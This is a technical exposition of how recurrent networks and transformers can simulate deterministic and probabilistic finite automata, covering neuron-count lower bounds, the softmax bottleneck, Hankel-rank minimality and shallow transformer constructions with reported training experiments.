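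Šíma and Wiedermann call this total the network's descriptional complexity. For their networks that recognize one fixed string of n bits, the counting argument gives a minimum of about n bits, because there are 2ⁿ such strings. Both of their constructions come within a constant factor of this minimum.

The matching constructions for threshold units store the bits in different places. A network of √m neurons has up to m connections, with O(log m) bits each if the weights are polynomial. With weights of −1 and 1, each connection holds only one bit, so the network needs m log m connections and √(m log m) neurons. In a network of m neurons with two inputs each, most of the information is in the wiring, since it takes about 2 log₂ m bits to specify where a neuron's inputs come from. A universal network with 25 neurons has at most about 675 weights, thresholds and initial values. For it to simulate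 an arbitrary automaton with a million states, these numbers would have to average almost 30,000 bits each.

Because this argument uses no property of neurons, it applies to transformers as well as recurrent networks. It also holds for networks that only have to be right on short strings. The three-stage automata differ on strings of fewer than 2 log₂ m symbols, and telling them apart takes about (m/4) log₂(m/4) bits when m is a power of 2. For strings of any length, a network with fixed wiring needs at least 1.2 million 16-bit parameters to simulate an arbitrary automaton with a million states.

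## Probabilistic automata and the size of recurrent language models

The size bounds so far apply to networks that accept or reject strings. A language model instead gives every string a probability, and two models can allow the same strings but give them different probabilities. Most language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns zero for finite scores, so these models all allow every string and differ only in the probabilities they assign. To simulate an automaton as a language model, a network has to reproduce the automaton's probabilities, which can take many more neurons.

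### Automata that generate strings

A probabilistic automaton gives each transition a probability, and gives each state an initial probability and a probability of ending the string there. The initial probabilities of all states add up to 1. For each state, the ending probability and the probabilities of the outgoing transitions also add up to 1. The probability of a run is the product of its first state's initial probability, its transition probabilities and its last state's ending probability. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that produce it. If the automaton is deterministic, each string has at most one run.

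The parity automaton becomes probabilistic if we add numbers such as these:

| State | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (initial) | 1/2, stay in even | 1/4, go to odd | 1/4 |
| odd | 1/4, stay in odd | 1/2, go to even | 1/4 |

The automaton generates the string 101 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/128. A language model also computes a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each next symbol and of an end marker. In a deterministic automaton, the current state determines all the next-symbol probabilities.

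### Adding an output matrix to Minsky's network

Svete and Cotterell keep Minsky's hidden layer, with its one neuron for each pair of state and symbol, and add an output matrix E. This matrix has a row for each symbol, a row for the end marker, and a column for each hidden neuron. The column for the pair (q, y) contains the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities in state q. For the parity automaton it is:

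| E | (even, 0) | (even, 1) | (odd, 0) | (odd, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln 1/2 | ln 1/2 | ln 1/4 | ln 1/4 |
| 1 | ln 1/4 | ln 1/4 | ln 1/2 | ln 1/2 |
| end | ln 1/4 | ln 1/4 | ln 1/4 | ln 1/4 |

The hidden vector h is one-hot, so the product Eh is a single column of E. The softmax function then turns this column z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

After the symbol 1, for example, the active neuron is (odd, 1). The network looks up the last column, and softmax returns 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which match the automaton's probabilities.

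A probability of zero needs the entry −∞, with the convention that −∞ times 0 is 0. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which returns the probability vector closest to its input, avoids infinite entries. Sparsemax leaves a probability vector unchanged, so E can contain the probabilities themselves.

### Equivalence with deterministic automata

The construction shows that threshold networks can represent every language model that a deterministic probabilistic automaton defines. Svete and Cotterell also prove the converse by turning each of the network's hidden vectors into a state of an automaton and using the network's output as the transition probabilities. The same conversion works for every recurrent network that stores its hidden entries in a fixed number of bits, although with 100 entries of 16 bits each, the automaton can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

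Cotterell and colleagues give an example of a network with two units, one for the symbol a and one for b. Each unit switches on when its symbol first appears and then stays on, so the network corresponds to an automaton with four states. In their output matrix, the b unit adds −∞ to the score of the end marker, so a string can never end once b has appeared. With these weights, finite strings have a total probability of only about 58 percent, and infinite sequences have the rest.

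A language model is tight if the probabilities of all finite strings sum to 1, and the equivalence theorem assumes that the model is tight. A probabilistic automaton is tight exactly when every state it can reach has a path to a final state. An automaton without useless states is therefore tight.

### A size bound from rank

The output matrix limits how small the network can be. Consider an automaton with the symbols a, b and c that remembers only the last symbol, and tends to repeat it. Its next-symbol probabilities are:

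| Next | Start | After a | After b | After c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| c | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| end | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Now compare each symbol with the end marker by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. These log-odds are either 0 or ln 3:

| Log-odds | Start | After a | After b | After c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
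| a | 0 | ln 3 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | ln 3 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | ln 3 |

In a softmax network, the log-odds of a symbol are the difference between two rows of E, multiplied by the hidden vector, which has D entries. One fixed matrix with D columns therefore produces the whole table from the hidden vectors, so the table's rank, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed D. Here the rank is 3, so the hidden vector needs at least three entries, even though two bits are enough to number the four states.

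Three threshold units are also enough, compared with the twelve in Minsky's network. The hidden state starts as the zero vector and then holds the one-hot code of the latest symbol. In the output matrix, each symbol's row has ln 3 in its own column and 0 elsewhere, and the end marker's row is all zeros. The version of this automaton with m symbols has m + 1 states and needs exactly m neurons. This argument gives specific automata that need many neurons, whereas the counting proofs show only that most automata do.

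The argument also applies to the table of log-probabilities, but the bound is weaker by one. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a network can produce the right probabilities from scores that differ from the log-probabilities by a constant in each column. These constants can change the rank by at most one, so D must be at least the rank of the log-probability table minus one. In the example, that table has rank 4. A bias vector in the output layer can lower the requirement by one more.

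*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) states the bound as a theorem that if the automaton's score table has rank R, every equivalent model needs a hidden size of at least R. Different score tables can give the same probabilities, so R has to be the smallest rank among them. The theorem requires the automaton to give every string a positive probability, since otherwise some logarithms are infinite. The theorem applies to any architecture that ends in an output matrix and softmax, including transformers, because the proof uses nothing else about the network.

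A network with as many hidden units as the rank may still be unable to simulate the automaton. Suppose the odds of a, b, c and the end marker in state k are 2ᵏ : 2⁻ᵏ : 1 : 1, for k from 0 to 3. All four columns of log-odds are multiples of one vector, so the rank is 1. But a single threshold unit has only two values, so it can't distinguish four states. Two units can, but the network must also compute the next state's code from the old one.

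This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Borenstein and colleagues note that practical automata can have tens or hundreds of thousands of states and symbols, while most neural language models have hidden vectors of a few thousand entries. They infer from the success of these models that real text must be close to a low-rank table. Their inference is plausible, but a low-rank approximation can work well on average and still be inaccurate in particular contexts.

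### Testing the published bounds

From here on, n is the number of states and m the number of symbols. The abstract of Svete and Cotterell's 2023 paper claims that an arbitrary deterministic automaton requires Ω(nm) neurons, which would make Minsky's network optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem is misprinted. As written, it states that the hidden size exceeds every function that grows faster than n, which contradicts the size of Minsky's network. The proof uses the rank argument and supports a different statement, that some automata with at least as many symbols as states require Ω(n) neurons.

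The paper's separate argument for growth with the alphabet doesn't cover networks with one-hot inputs. Even if both bounds held, they wouldn't imply a bound on the product. Svete and colleagues (2024) give a weaker lower bound of Ω(min(n, m)), based on the softmax bottleneck, and call it a conjecture for the networks they study. A rank argument can't give a stronger bound, because the table of log-odds has m rows and n columns and so has rank at most min(n, m).

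The product bound is false when the alphabet is much larger than the number of states. For an automaton with n states, a network with one neuron for each pair of old and new states needs at most n² + 1 neurons, whatever the size of the alphabet. The network's state always determines the automaton's current state, so an output matrix can supply the right probabilities. For 10 states and 1,000 symbols, this network has at most 101 neurons, while the product of states and symbols is 10,000.

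For small alphabets, the figure of min(n, m) is far too low if the network uses threshold units. Take an automaton with a single symbol and n states in a cycle. In the first state the odds of continuing rather than ending are 2 to 1, in the next they are 3 to 1, then 5 to 1, and so on through the first n prime numbers. The table of log-odds has only one row, so its rank is 1. But a threshold network needs at least n units, for the following reason:

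1. The log-odds in each state are a sum of fixed weights, one for each unit that is on.
2. Suppose the network has fewer than n units. The n hidden vectors then have fewer than n entries each, all of them 0 or 1. Some combination of these vectors with whole-number coefficients, not all zero, must add up to the zero vector.
3. The same combination of the log-odds ln 2, ln 3, ln 5 and so on must then be 0.
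4. Taking exponentials gives a product of powers of different primes that equals 1, although not all the powers are zero. Unique factorization into primes makes this impossible.

Minsky's network for this automaton has exactly n neurons, so it is the smallest possible. The same argument gives a bound of n for larger alphabets, because it uses only the odds of one symbol against the end marker.

| States and symbols | nm | min(n, m) | Minimum with threshold units, for some automata | Network with one update per symbol |
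|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 101 |

If the network may take several updates per symbol, O(√(nm)) neurons can compute a short code for the next state, and n more can decode it for the output matrix. When the alphabet is no larger than the number of states, such networks therefore need Θ(n) neurons in the worst case. Matching the probabilities exactly thus takes many more neurons than recognizing strings over a two-symbol alphabet, which takes only on the order of √n.

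The bound of n neurons applies only to networks that reproduce the probabilities exactly, and approximating them takes fewer neurons. Twenty threshold units, each with half the weight of the one before, can represent any log-odds to within about a millionth of their range. For a fixed accuracy and a two-symbol alphabet, the output needs a constant number of such units, and order √n neurons are again enough to compute their values over several updates.

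### Automata without a deterministic equivalent

One can make any ordinary finite automaton deterministic, but this is not true of probabilistic automata. Svete and colleagues give an example with three states. The automaton starts by producing an a and moves to state 1 with probability 0.4 or to state 2 with probability 0.6. State 1 then produces another b with probability 0.9 and ends with probability 0.1. State 2 produces another b with probability 0.1 and ends with probability 0.9. Adding the two possible runs gives

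p(abᵏ) = 0.04 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.54 × 0.1ᵏ.

The next table gives the probability that the automaton has produced the string so far and is now in each state, together with the chance that the string ends there:

| String so far | In state 1 | In state 2 | Total | Chance of ending next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.580 |
| ab | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.214 |
| abb | 0.324 | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.115 |
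| abbb | 0.2916 | 0.0006 | 0.2922 | 0.102 |

Each b makes state 1 more likely, so the chance of ending keeps falling toward 0.1 but never reaches it. In a deterministic automaton with r states, the chance of ending can take at most r different values. So no deterministic automaton can match this one, and neither can a network of threshold units.

Every string in the set is an a followed by any number of b's. The subset construction would merge states 1 and 2 into one set, but predicting the next symbol also requires knowing how likely each state in the set is. If both states had the same probabilities, merging them would lose nothing. The difference may be negligible in practice. After four b's the chance of ending is already 0.1002, so a deterministic automaton with a few states would be a very close approximation.

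### Carrying the state probabilities in a ReLU network

Svete and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network with ReLUs can store the state probabilities directly. It has nm hidden neurons, like Minsky's network. After reading a string, the neuron for (q, y) contains the probability that the automaton has produced this string and is now in state q, provided that y was the last symbol. Otherwise it contains 0. The weights are almost the same as Minsky's:

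- The recurrence matrix U has the transition probabilities where Minsky's has 1s.
- The input matrix V adds 1 to every neuron whose symbol has arrived.
- Every bias is −1.

After the a in the example, the neurons for (1, a) and (2, a) contain 0.4 and 0.6. When b arrives, the neuron for (1, b) receives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through U, plus 1 from the input and −1 from the bias, so it outputs 0.36. The neuron for (2, b) outputs 0.06. A neuron whose symbol hasn't arrived receives at most 1 from U, and the bias lowers this to 0 or less, so the ReLU outputs 0. A threshold unit would output 1 for both 0.36 and 0.06, and the network would lose the probabilities.

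The precision needed to store these numbers grows in proportion to the string's length, because each symbol multiplies them by fixed fractions, which adds at most a constant number of bits. After 1,000 b's, the value for state 1 is 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰. Writing it as an exact fraction takes about 6,500 bits for the numerator and denominator together.

Even when a deterministic equivalent exists, it can have exponentially more states, so building the network from the nondeterministic automaton can save many neurons. Linear precision also makes these networks more powerful than finite automata. For example, Svete and colleagues point out that the networks can generate correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can do.

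### From state probabilities to next-symbol probabilities

The hidden state contains the probability of each state together with the string so far. To predict the next symbol, the network has to divide by the total. After ab, for example, the chance of ending is (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.06) / 0.42 = 0.214. An output matrix can compute the numerator but can't divide by a number that changes with the input. Svete and colleagues prove four results, which handle this step in different ways:

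| Output function | Normalization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the hidden vector by its total, then apply the output matrix | sparsemax | Exact |
| Apply the output matrix, then take logarithms, with log 0 = −∞ | softmax | Exact |
| Apply the output matrix, then take ordinary logarithms | softmax | As close as desired |
| Feed-forward network of ReLUs | softmax | As close as desired |

With softmax, the network doesn't need a separate division. After ab, the output matrix gives 0 for a, 0.33 for b and 0.09 for the end marker. Softmax converts the logarithms of these values back to the values themselves and divides each by their sum, 0.42, which gives the correct probabilities. The only obstacle is the logarithm of 0, which is −∞, because real networks don't output −∞.

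The approximate results avoid this problem by changing the automaton slightly. They add a small number δ to the probability of every possible transition and every ending, then rescale so that each state's probabilities add up to 1. With three states and two symbols, each state has six transitions and one ending, so the rescaling divides by 1 + 7δ. The new automaton has full support (every string has a positive probability), so the required logarithms are finite.

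Svete and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all strings y. It equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of strings. Small errors in the next-symbol probabilities could accumulate over a long string, and strings can be arbitrarily long. In a tight model, however, one can choose a length beyond which all strings together have a probability as small as desired, so the network only has to be accurate on the finitely many shorter strings.

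On those strings, the values whose logarithms the network needs stay above some positive minimum. A feed-forward network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate the logarithm on such a range as closely as desired, by a standard approximation theorem. This gives the fourth result, which is the closest to ordinary practice. The result doesn't limit the width of the hidden layer, so the count of nm neurons covers only the recurrent part.

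The proofs assume that the automaton has no useless states, which guarantees tightness. The small change by δ creates full support, so the original automaton does not need to have it.

All four results use a nonlinear output function, so the rank bound doesn't apply directly to their recurrent state. A feed-forward output network could map a single number with n possible values to n unrelated distributions. The rank then limits the width of the last layer before softmax instead of the size of the recurrent state. Svete and colleagues' conjectured minimum of min(n, m) therefore requires a linear output layer, which their own constructions don't have.

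### An exact minimum for linear networks

A matrix rank gives the exact minimum size of a second-order network, the type that Omlin and Giles used, if the network has no activation function. With one-hot inputs, each symbol y selects a matrix A_y, and the update is hₜ = A_y hₜ₋₁. The output for a string is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state. Such a network is a weighted automaton, which is like a probabilistic automaton except that its weights can be any real numbers.

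Let f(w) be the number that the network should output for the string w, such as the string's probability. The Hankel matrix of f has a row for every possible beginning u and a column for every possible ending v, with f(uv) in row u and column v. A theorem that goes back to Carlyle and Paz and to Fliess in the 1970s states that the smallest linear second-order network for f has exactly as many hidden entries as the rank of this matrix. If the rank is infinite, no finite network of this kind computes f.

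The proof first shows that a network with D hidden entries has a Hankel matrix of rank at most D. After the network reads u, its output for each fixed v is a linear function of the hidden vector, so the Hankel matrix is the product of a matrix with D columns and a matrix with D rows. The proof then shows that if the rank is R, R hidden entries are enough. Every row is a combination of R chosen rows, and the hidden vector can store the R coefficients. Reading y replaces the row for u with the row for uy, which is a linear operation, so an R × R matrix can carry it out.

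Part of the Hankel matrix for the three-state example is:

| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: b | Ending: a |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| a | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0 |
| ab | 0.09 | 0.0378 | 0 |

These three rows are linearly independent, so the rank is at least 3. It can't be higher because the automaton gives a linear network with three hidden entries. A linear network therefore needs only three real numbers in its hidden state to generate the distribution, although no deterministic automaton of any size can generate it.

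The theorem is closely related to Nerode's test for regular languages. If f is 1 for strings in a language and 0 for all others, two prefixes are equivalent in Nerode's sense exactly when their rows are identical. The smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each distinct row, while the smallest linear network has only as many entries as there are linearly independent rows, so it can have fewer entries than the automaton has states but never more. Like the ReLU construction, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. It also concerns the probability of a whole string, so predicting the next symbol still requires a division.

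Rank arguments rely on subtraction, which some number systems used for weights don't allow. One such system uses the maximum in place of addition, and addition in place of multiplication. Böhm and Schmid (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Establish a Lower Bound*, study networks that correspond one to one with weighted automata over these systems. Their algorithm looks for a contradiction between a proposed size and the shortest strings with nonzero values. For a function that counts the X's after the last o in a string, it shows that one state is too few, and two are enough. If the algorithm finds no contradiction, the proposed size may still be too small, and Böhm and Schmid leave open whether training can succeed in that case.

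### Which automata networks learned in 2024

In 2024, Borenstein and colleagues tested which distributions networks learn in practice. They used 2,100 random deterministic automata, each with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They controlled the rank of each score table directly, so automata with the same transitions could have different ranks. They drew 20,000 strings for each dataset and trained networks with various hidden sizes. By the count in their results section, they trained about 15,000 transformers and about 15,000 LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that use gates to control what they store.

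They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per string that come from using the network's probabilities instead of the automaton's. A linear regression then estimated how the error changed when each property rose by one standard deviation:

| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the score table | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Expected string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
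| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Hidden size of the network | −0.63 | −2.76 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Number of transitions | +0.23 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Smaller of the numbers of states and symbols | −0.15 (not significant) | −1.36 |

For recurrent networks, rank had the largest effect, about six times that of the number of states. For transformers, string length and entropy mattered more. With every property at its average, the predicted error was 8.7 for recurrent networks and 13.5 for transformers. The comparison between the two architectures is weak evidence, because Borenstein and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each language, and they consider such tuning especially important for transformers.

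The effect of rank is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly. Under the theorem, an exact match is impossible when the hidden size is below the rank, whereas the regression fits one linear trend across all sizes. Part of the length effect is built into the measure, because the divergence adds up the errors at every symbol. The negative effect of entropy is less obvious, but Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a very random automaton is easy to imitate because it has little structure to learn.

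## Simulating an automaton with few transformer layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers regardless of the string's length, so it has to simulate all of an automaton's steps within those layers. For a string of T symbols, simulating one step per layer takes T layers. A better method needs about log₂ T, and for some automata the number of layers doesn't depend on T.

### One layer per symbol

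The direct method unrolls the automaton. Layer t receives the state after t − 1 symbols, reads the t-th symbol and passes on the new state. Each step uses Minsky's units for the pairs of state and symbol, then units that add up the outputs for pairs leading to the same next state. Dhayalkar proves that unrolled ReLU networks can match any deterministic automaton exactly on strings of a given length.

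Dhayalkar also trained networks with this layout on parity. The networks made no errors up to length 7, but mean accuracy fell to 99.8 percent at length 8 and 98.2 percent at length 10. The theorem guarantees that weights with perfect accuracy exist at every length, so these errors come from training.

Processing one symbol per layer requires a deep network, since a string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) mentions a crude way to save layers by processing √T symbols per layer, where T is the length of the string. For 100 bits this takes only 10 layers, but each layer has to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible blocks of symbols. For 10,000 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible blocks. The paper's own construction avoids this exponential width.

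### Combining functions in pairs

Each symbol acts as a function that sends every state to its next state. In the parity automaton, 0 is the function "keep" and 1 is the function "flip". The effect of a string is the composition of its functions, in order. Because composition is associative, the functions can be grouped in any way that preserves their order. For example, one can combine the third and fourth functions before combining the first two.

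Liu and colleagues use a standard algorithm from parallel computing that works at all positions at once. In the first round, every position combines its function with the one a single place to its left. In the second round it looks two places to the left, and in the third round four places. For the string 10110110, with K for "keep" and F for "flip", the rounds give:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
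|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function at the start | F | K | F | F | K | F | F | K |
| After round 1 | F | F | F | K | F | F | K | F |
| After round 2 | F | F | K | F | K | F | F | K |
| After round 3 | F | F | K | F | F | K | F | F |

Position 8 covers symbols 7 and 8 after the first round, symbols 5 to 8 after the second, and the whole string after the third. Its final function is "flip", which turns the initial state "even" into "odd". This is correct because the string contains five 1s. The other positions also end up with the right function for the string up to that point. Each round doubles the number of symbols that a position covers, so ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds are enough, which is ten rounds for 1,000 symbols.

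A position in the middle of the string has to store a function because the state in which its stretch begins isn't available yet. The function gives the ending state for each of the n possible starting states, so it is a list of n numbers. With three states, for example, the list (1, 1, 2) means that states 1 and 2 lead to state 1, and state 3 leads to state 2. Liu and colleagues give each position a vector of 2n + 2 entries, which holds two such lists and two coordinates for the position in the string.

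Each round takes one transformer layer. In that layer, one attention head copies each position's own function, and a second head copies the function from 1, 2, 4 or more places to the left, depending on the round. If that place is before the first symbol, the second head copies the function "go to the initial state" from padding.

The feed-forward network then composes the two functions. Let g be the earlier function and f the later one, so that the new list must contain f(g(q)) for each state q. For every pair of states q and q′, the network first computes an indicator s, which is 1 if g(q) = q′ and 0 otherwise. It then computes

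ReLU(f(q′) + n·s − n).

This equals f(q′) if s is 1. If s is 0, it equals 0, because f(q′) is at most n. Summing over all q′ gives f(g(q)). The network needs on the order of n² units. The theorem gives a width of n² + n, but the proof uses four ReLUs per indicator, which makes 4n² + n. For an automaton with 10 states and strings of 1,000 symbols, the transformer has 10 layers, vectors of 22 entries, and 410 units in the feed-forward network.

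### One set of weights for every length

In Liu and colleagues' construction, the weights depend on T and differ from layer to layer, so longer strings require a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a single set of weights can handle all lengths. Their transformer applies the same eight layers ⌈log₂ T⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. It combines the functions in a tree:

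1. At the start, every position is active and stores the function of its own symbol.
2. In each repetition, every active position fetches the function of the nearest active position to its left and combines it with its own.
3. Every active position then counts the active positions up to and including itself. It stays active if this count is even, so about half of them drop out.
4. If the last active position drops out, its block has no partner. An end marker after the string adds that block's function to its own. For a string of 13 symbols, the end marker collects blocks of 1, 4 and 8 symbols.

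The third step accounts for the eight layers. Deciding whether a count is even is itself a parity problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal solve it with a general seven-layer procedure for dividing small whole numbers. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing the vector. Repeating a layer would therefore add new values to old ones, so the construction has to subtract each old value explicitly.

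If the weights may depend on the length and differ between layers, four layers per round are enough:

| Construction | Layers for T symbols | Layers for 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One layer per symbol | T | 1,000 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, repeated layers | 8⌈log₂ T⌉ + 9 | 89 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, varying weights | 4⌈log₂ T⌉ + 5 | 45 |
| Liu and colleagues | ⌈log₂ T⌉ | 10 |

The layers aren't quite comparable, because Liu and colleagues use a deeper feed-forward network in each one and leave out some standard parts of a transformer.

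Solving the formula with varying weights for string length gives a length that a transformer of fixed depth can certainly handle. This length is 64 symbols for 32 layers, a common depth for small language models, and 262,144 symbols for 80 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction lists 107 and 440,000 symbols for these depths, but their formula requires one more layer for each of those lengths.

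### Low precision

Liu and colleagues store each position in the string as an angle on a circle. In a long string, neighbouring positions have almost the same angle, so attention needs very large weights to pick out the right one. For 1,000 symbols and 10 states, their bound allows weights of about 30,000.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) instead write the position in binary, with one vector entry per bit. Any two positions differ in at least one bit, which keeps the attention scores well apart. All weight matrices and stored vectors then contain only −1, 0 and 1, and every layer has a single attention head. Depth and width are both O(log T), although the constant factor for the width depends on the automaton.

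This first version uses idealized attention that puts weight only on the best-matching positions. Brösamle and Eckstein then convert it to ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers. They calculate that the construction still works when rounded to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ symbols. Encoding a position still takes about log₂ T bits, but these bits now add to the network's width instead of the precision of a few entries.

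### Automata that need only constant depth

Parity needs only one layer, rather than log₂ T, because attention can add up a whole string at once. If a head gives every position the same weight, its output is proportional to the number of 1s, and the feed-forward network only has to determine whether that number is odd. One layer is also enough for any counter modulo k. However, the feed-forward network needs separate units for every possible total, so its width grows in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues note that units with a periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove this dependence.

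Simulating a memory unit, an automaton in which each symbol either writes a particular state or leaves the current state unchanged, also takes one layer. The unit's state depends only on the latest symbol that wrote a state. An attention head can find that symbol by ignoring symbols that leave the state unchanged and favouring later positions.

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be simulated by a cascade of memory units and components based on simple groups. Each component in the cascade receives the input symbol and the current states of the components before it. A group, in this setting, is a set of reversible functions on the states that contains every composition and every inverse of its members. A simple group can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored into smaller numbers.

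The simplest such groups are cyclic, and their components count modulo a prime. An automaton is solvable if its cascade needs no other groups. Each component then takes a constant number of layers, and the length of the cascade depends only on the automaton, so the total depth also depends only on the automaton.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car on a circular track. Suppose the track has four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The symbol A moves the car one place in its current direction, and R reverses the direction. The automaton has eight states, one for each position and direction. The order of the symbols matters, so counting the A's isn't enough. But the direction depends only on whether the number of R's is odd, which is a parity problem. Once the direction is available at every position, each A becomes +1 or −1, and the rest is addition modulo 4:

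| Symbol | A | A | R | A | A | A | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| Signed move | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One layer computes the direction, a second converts the moves, and a third adds them up. Liu and colleagues' general formula for such a pair of components gives four layers because it includes a final step that undoes the conversion. That step is unnecessary for the car, since the running total modulo 4 is already its position. Three layers are enough for a string of any length, as long as the feed-forward network is wide enough for the totals.

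For any solvable automaton with n states, the depth is O(n² log n). The cascade has at most n levels, and the components within a level run in parallel. A component whose group has G members takes at most 3 log₂ G layers. There are n! reversible functions on n states, so log₂ G is at most n log₂ n. Multiplying by the n levels gives the bound.

This general bound is rarely useful in practice. For 10 states, it is about 650 layers, and combining functions in pairs would need that many only for strings of 2⁶⁵⁰ symbols. The width can also grow exponentially with n, or even faster. Constant depth is an advantage mainly for automata with a short cascade, such as the car.

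Some automata with a long cascade have a different kind of shortcut. One example has n positions in a row with a wall at each end, and each input symbol moves the automaton left or right unless a wall is in the way. Liu and colleagues simulate this automaton with two layers for every n. The first layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls. The second finds the last time the automaton was at a wall, and adding the moves since then to that wall's position gives the current position. This construction needs an extra operation that takes a maximum. With only standard parts, the depth is still constant if the width is allowed to be exponential in n.

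All automata with up to four states are solvable. With five states, the symbols can generate all 60 even permutations of the states, which form a simple group that isn't cyclic, and constant depth is then impossible under a standard conjecture. (Liu and colleagues give 60 as the smallest number of states for such an automaton, but 60 is the number of permutations.)

### Which automata shallow transformers learned

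Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces such shortcuts. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. Given a random string of 100 symbols, each network had to output the automaton's state at every position. Training used new strings throughout and covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so the networks could not memorize them. Liu and colleagues ran each combination of automaton and depth 20 times and measured the percentage of positions with the correct state.

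For every automaton, the best run exceeded 99 percent at some depth. The table shows a selection:

| Automaton | Best run, 2 layers | Best run, 6 layers | Best run, 10 layers | Best run, 16 layers | Median run, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine positions between walls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Car on four positions | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
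| Even permutations of 4 objects | 35.4 | 82.3 | 99.1 | 100 | 74.1 |
| All permutations of 4 objects | 17.6 | 44.8 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 71.0 |
| Even permutations of 5 objects (not solvable) | 23.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All permutations of 5 objects (not solvable) | 11.8 | 28.4 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 59.0 |

The networks didn't use one layer per symbol, since they had at most 16 layers for 100 symbols. But the experiment can't show whether they used constant-depth or logarithmic-depth solutions. Seven rounds of combining functions cover 128 symbols, so seven layers are enough for any of these automata, solvable or not. Networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the even permutations of five objects at exactly seven layers, but needed ten layers to pass 99 percent on the even permutations of four objects, which form a solvable group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier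 to learn because its states give the network more information during training.

The scores also allow more errors than they seem to. With 100 positions per string, 99.9 percent accuracy means an average of one error in every ten strings. Training was unreliable too. With eight layers, the best parity network reached 99.7 percent, but the median was 84.9 percent.

In a four-layer network that Liu and colleagues trained to track a position between walls, the first layer spread its attention evenly, as expected if it computes a running total. Some heads in the last layer attended to the most recent step at which the automaton was at a wall, and not to any earlier step. This closely matches the two-layer construction, but the researchers could interpret only a few simple networks this way.

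### Failures on shifted and longer inputs

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to compute parity on strings of 40 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and changed the proportion of 1s at test time. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half. An LSTM trained on the same task stayed at 100 percent.

The one-layer solution for parity suggests a reason. A network that counts the 1s has to learn separately whether each total is odd or even. In training strings of 40 fair bits, the total is usually close to 20, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 90 percent of the bits are 1s, the average total is 36, which almost never occurs in training. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by their number of 1s, accuracy was lower for totals that were rarer in training. A recurrent solution stores only whether the count so far is even or odd, so it works equally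 well on unusual totals.

Longer strings caused similar failures. The accuracy of transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols dropped quickly on longer ones, for both parity and nested brackets. This was partly because the transformers had not seen the later positions during training. Adding a random offset to the position numbers during training helped considerably, but the results remained imperfect.

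A more complete remedy was to make the transformer work step by step. Liu and colleagues had it output the state after each symbol and biased its attention toward recent positions. It then generalized to longer strings and to other proportions of 1s. Without the bias, outputting the states did not help with longer strings, because the network could still use the old shortcut instead of the states it had output. The remedy is slower than the shortcut because the network again takes one step per symbol.

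Transformers also became much less accurate on the permutations of five objects when the training data included the state at only some positions, but LSTMs did not.

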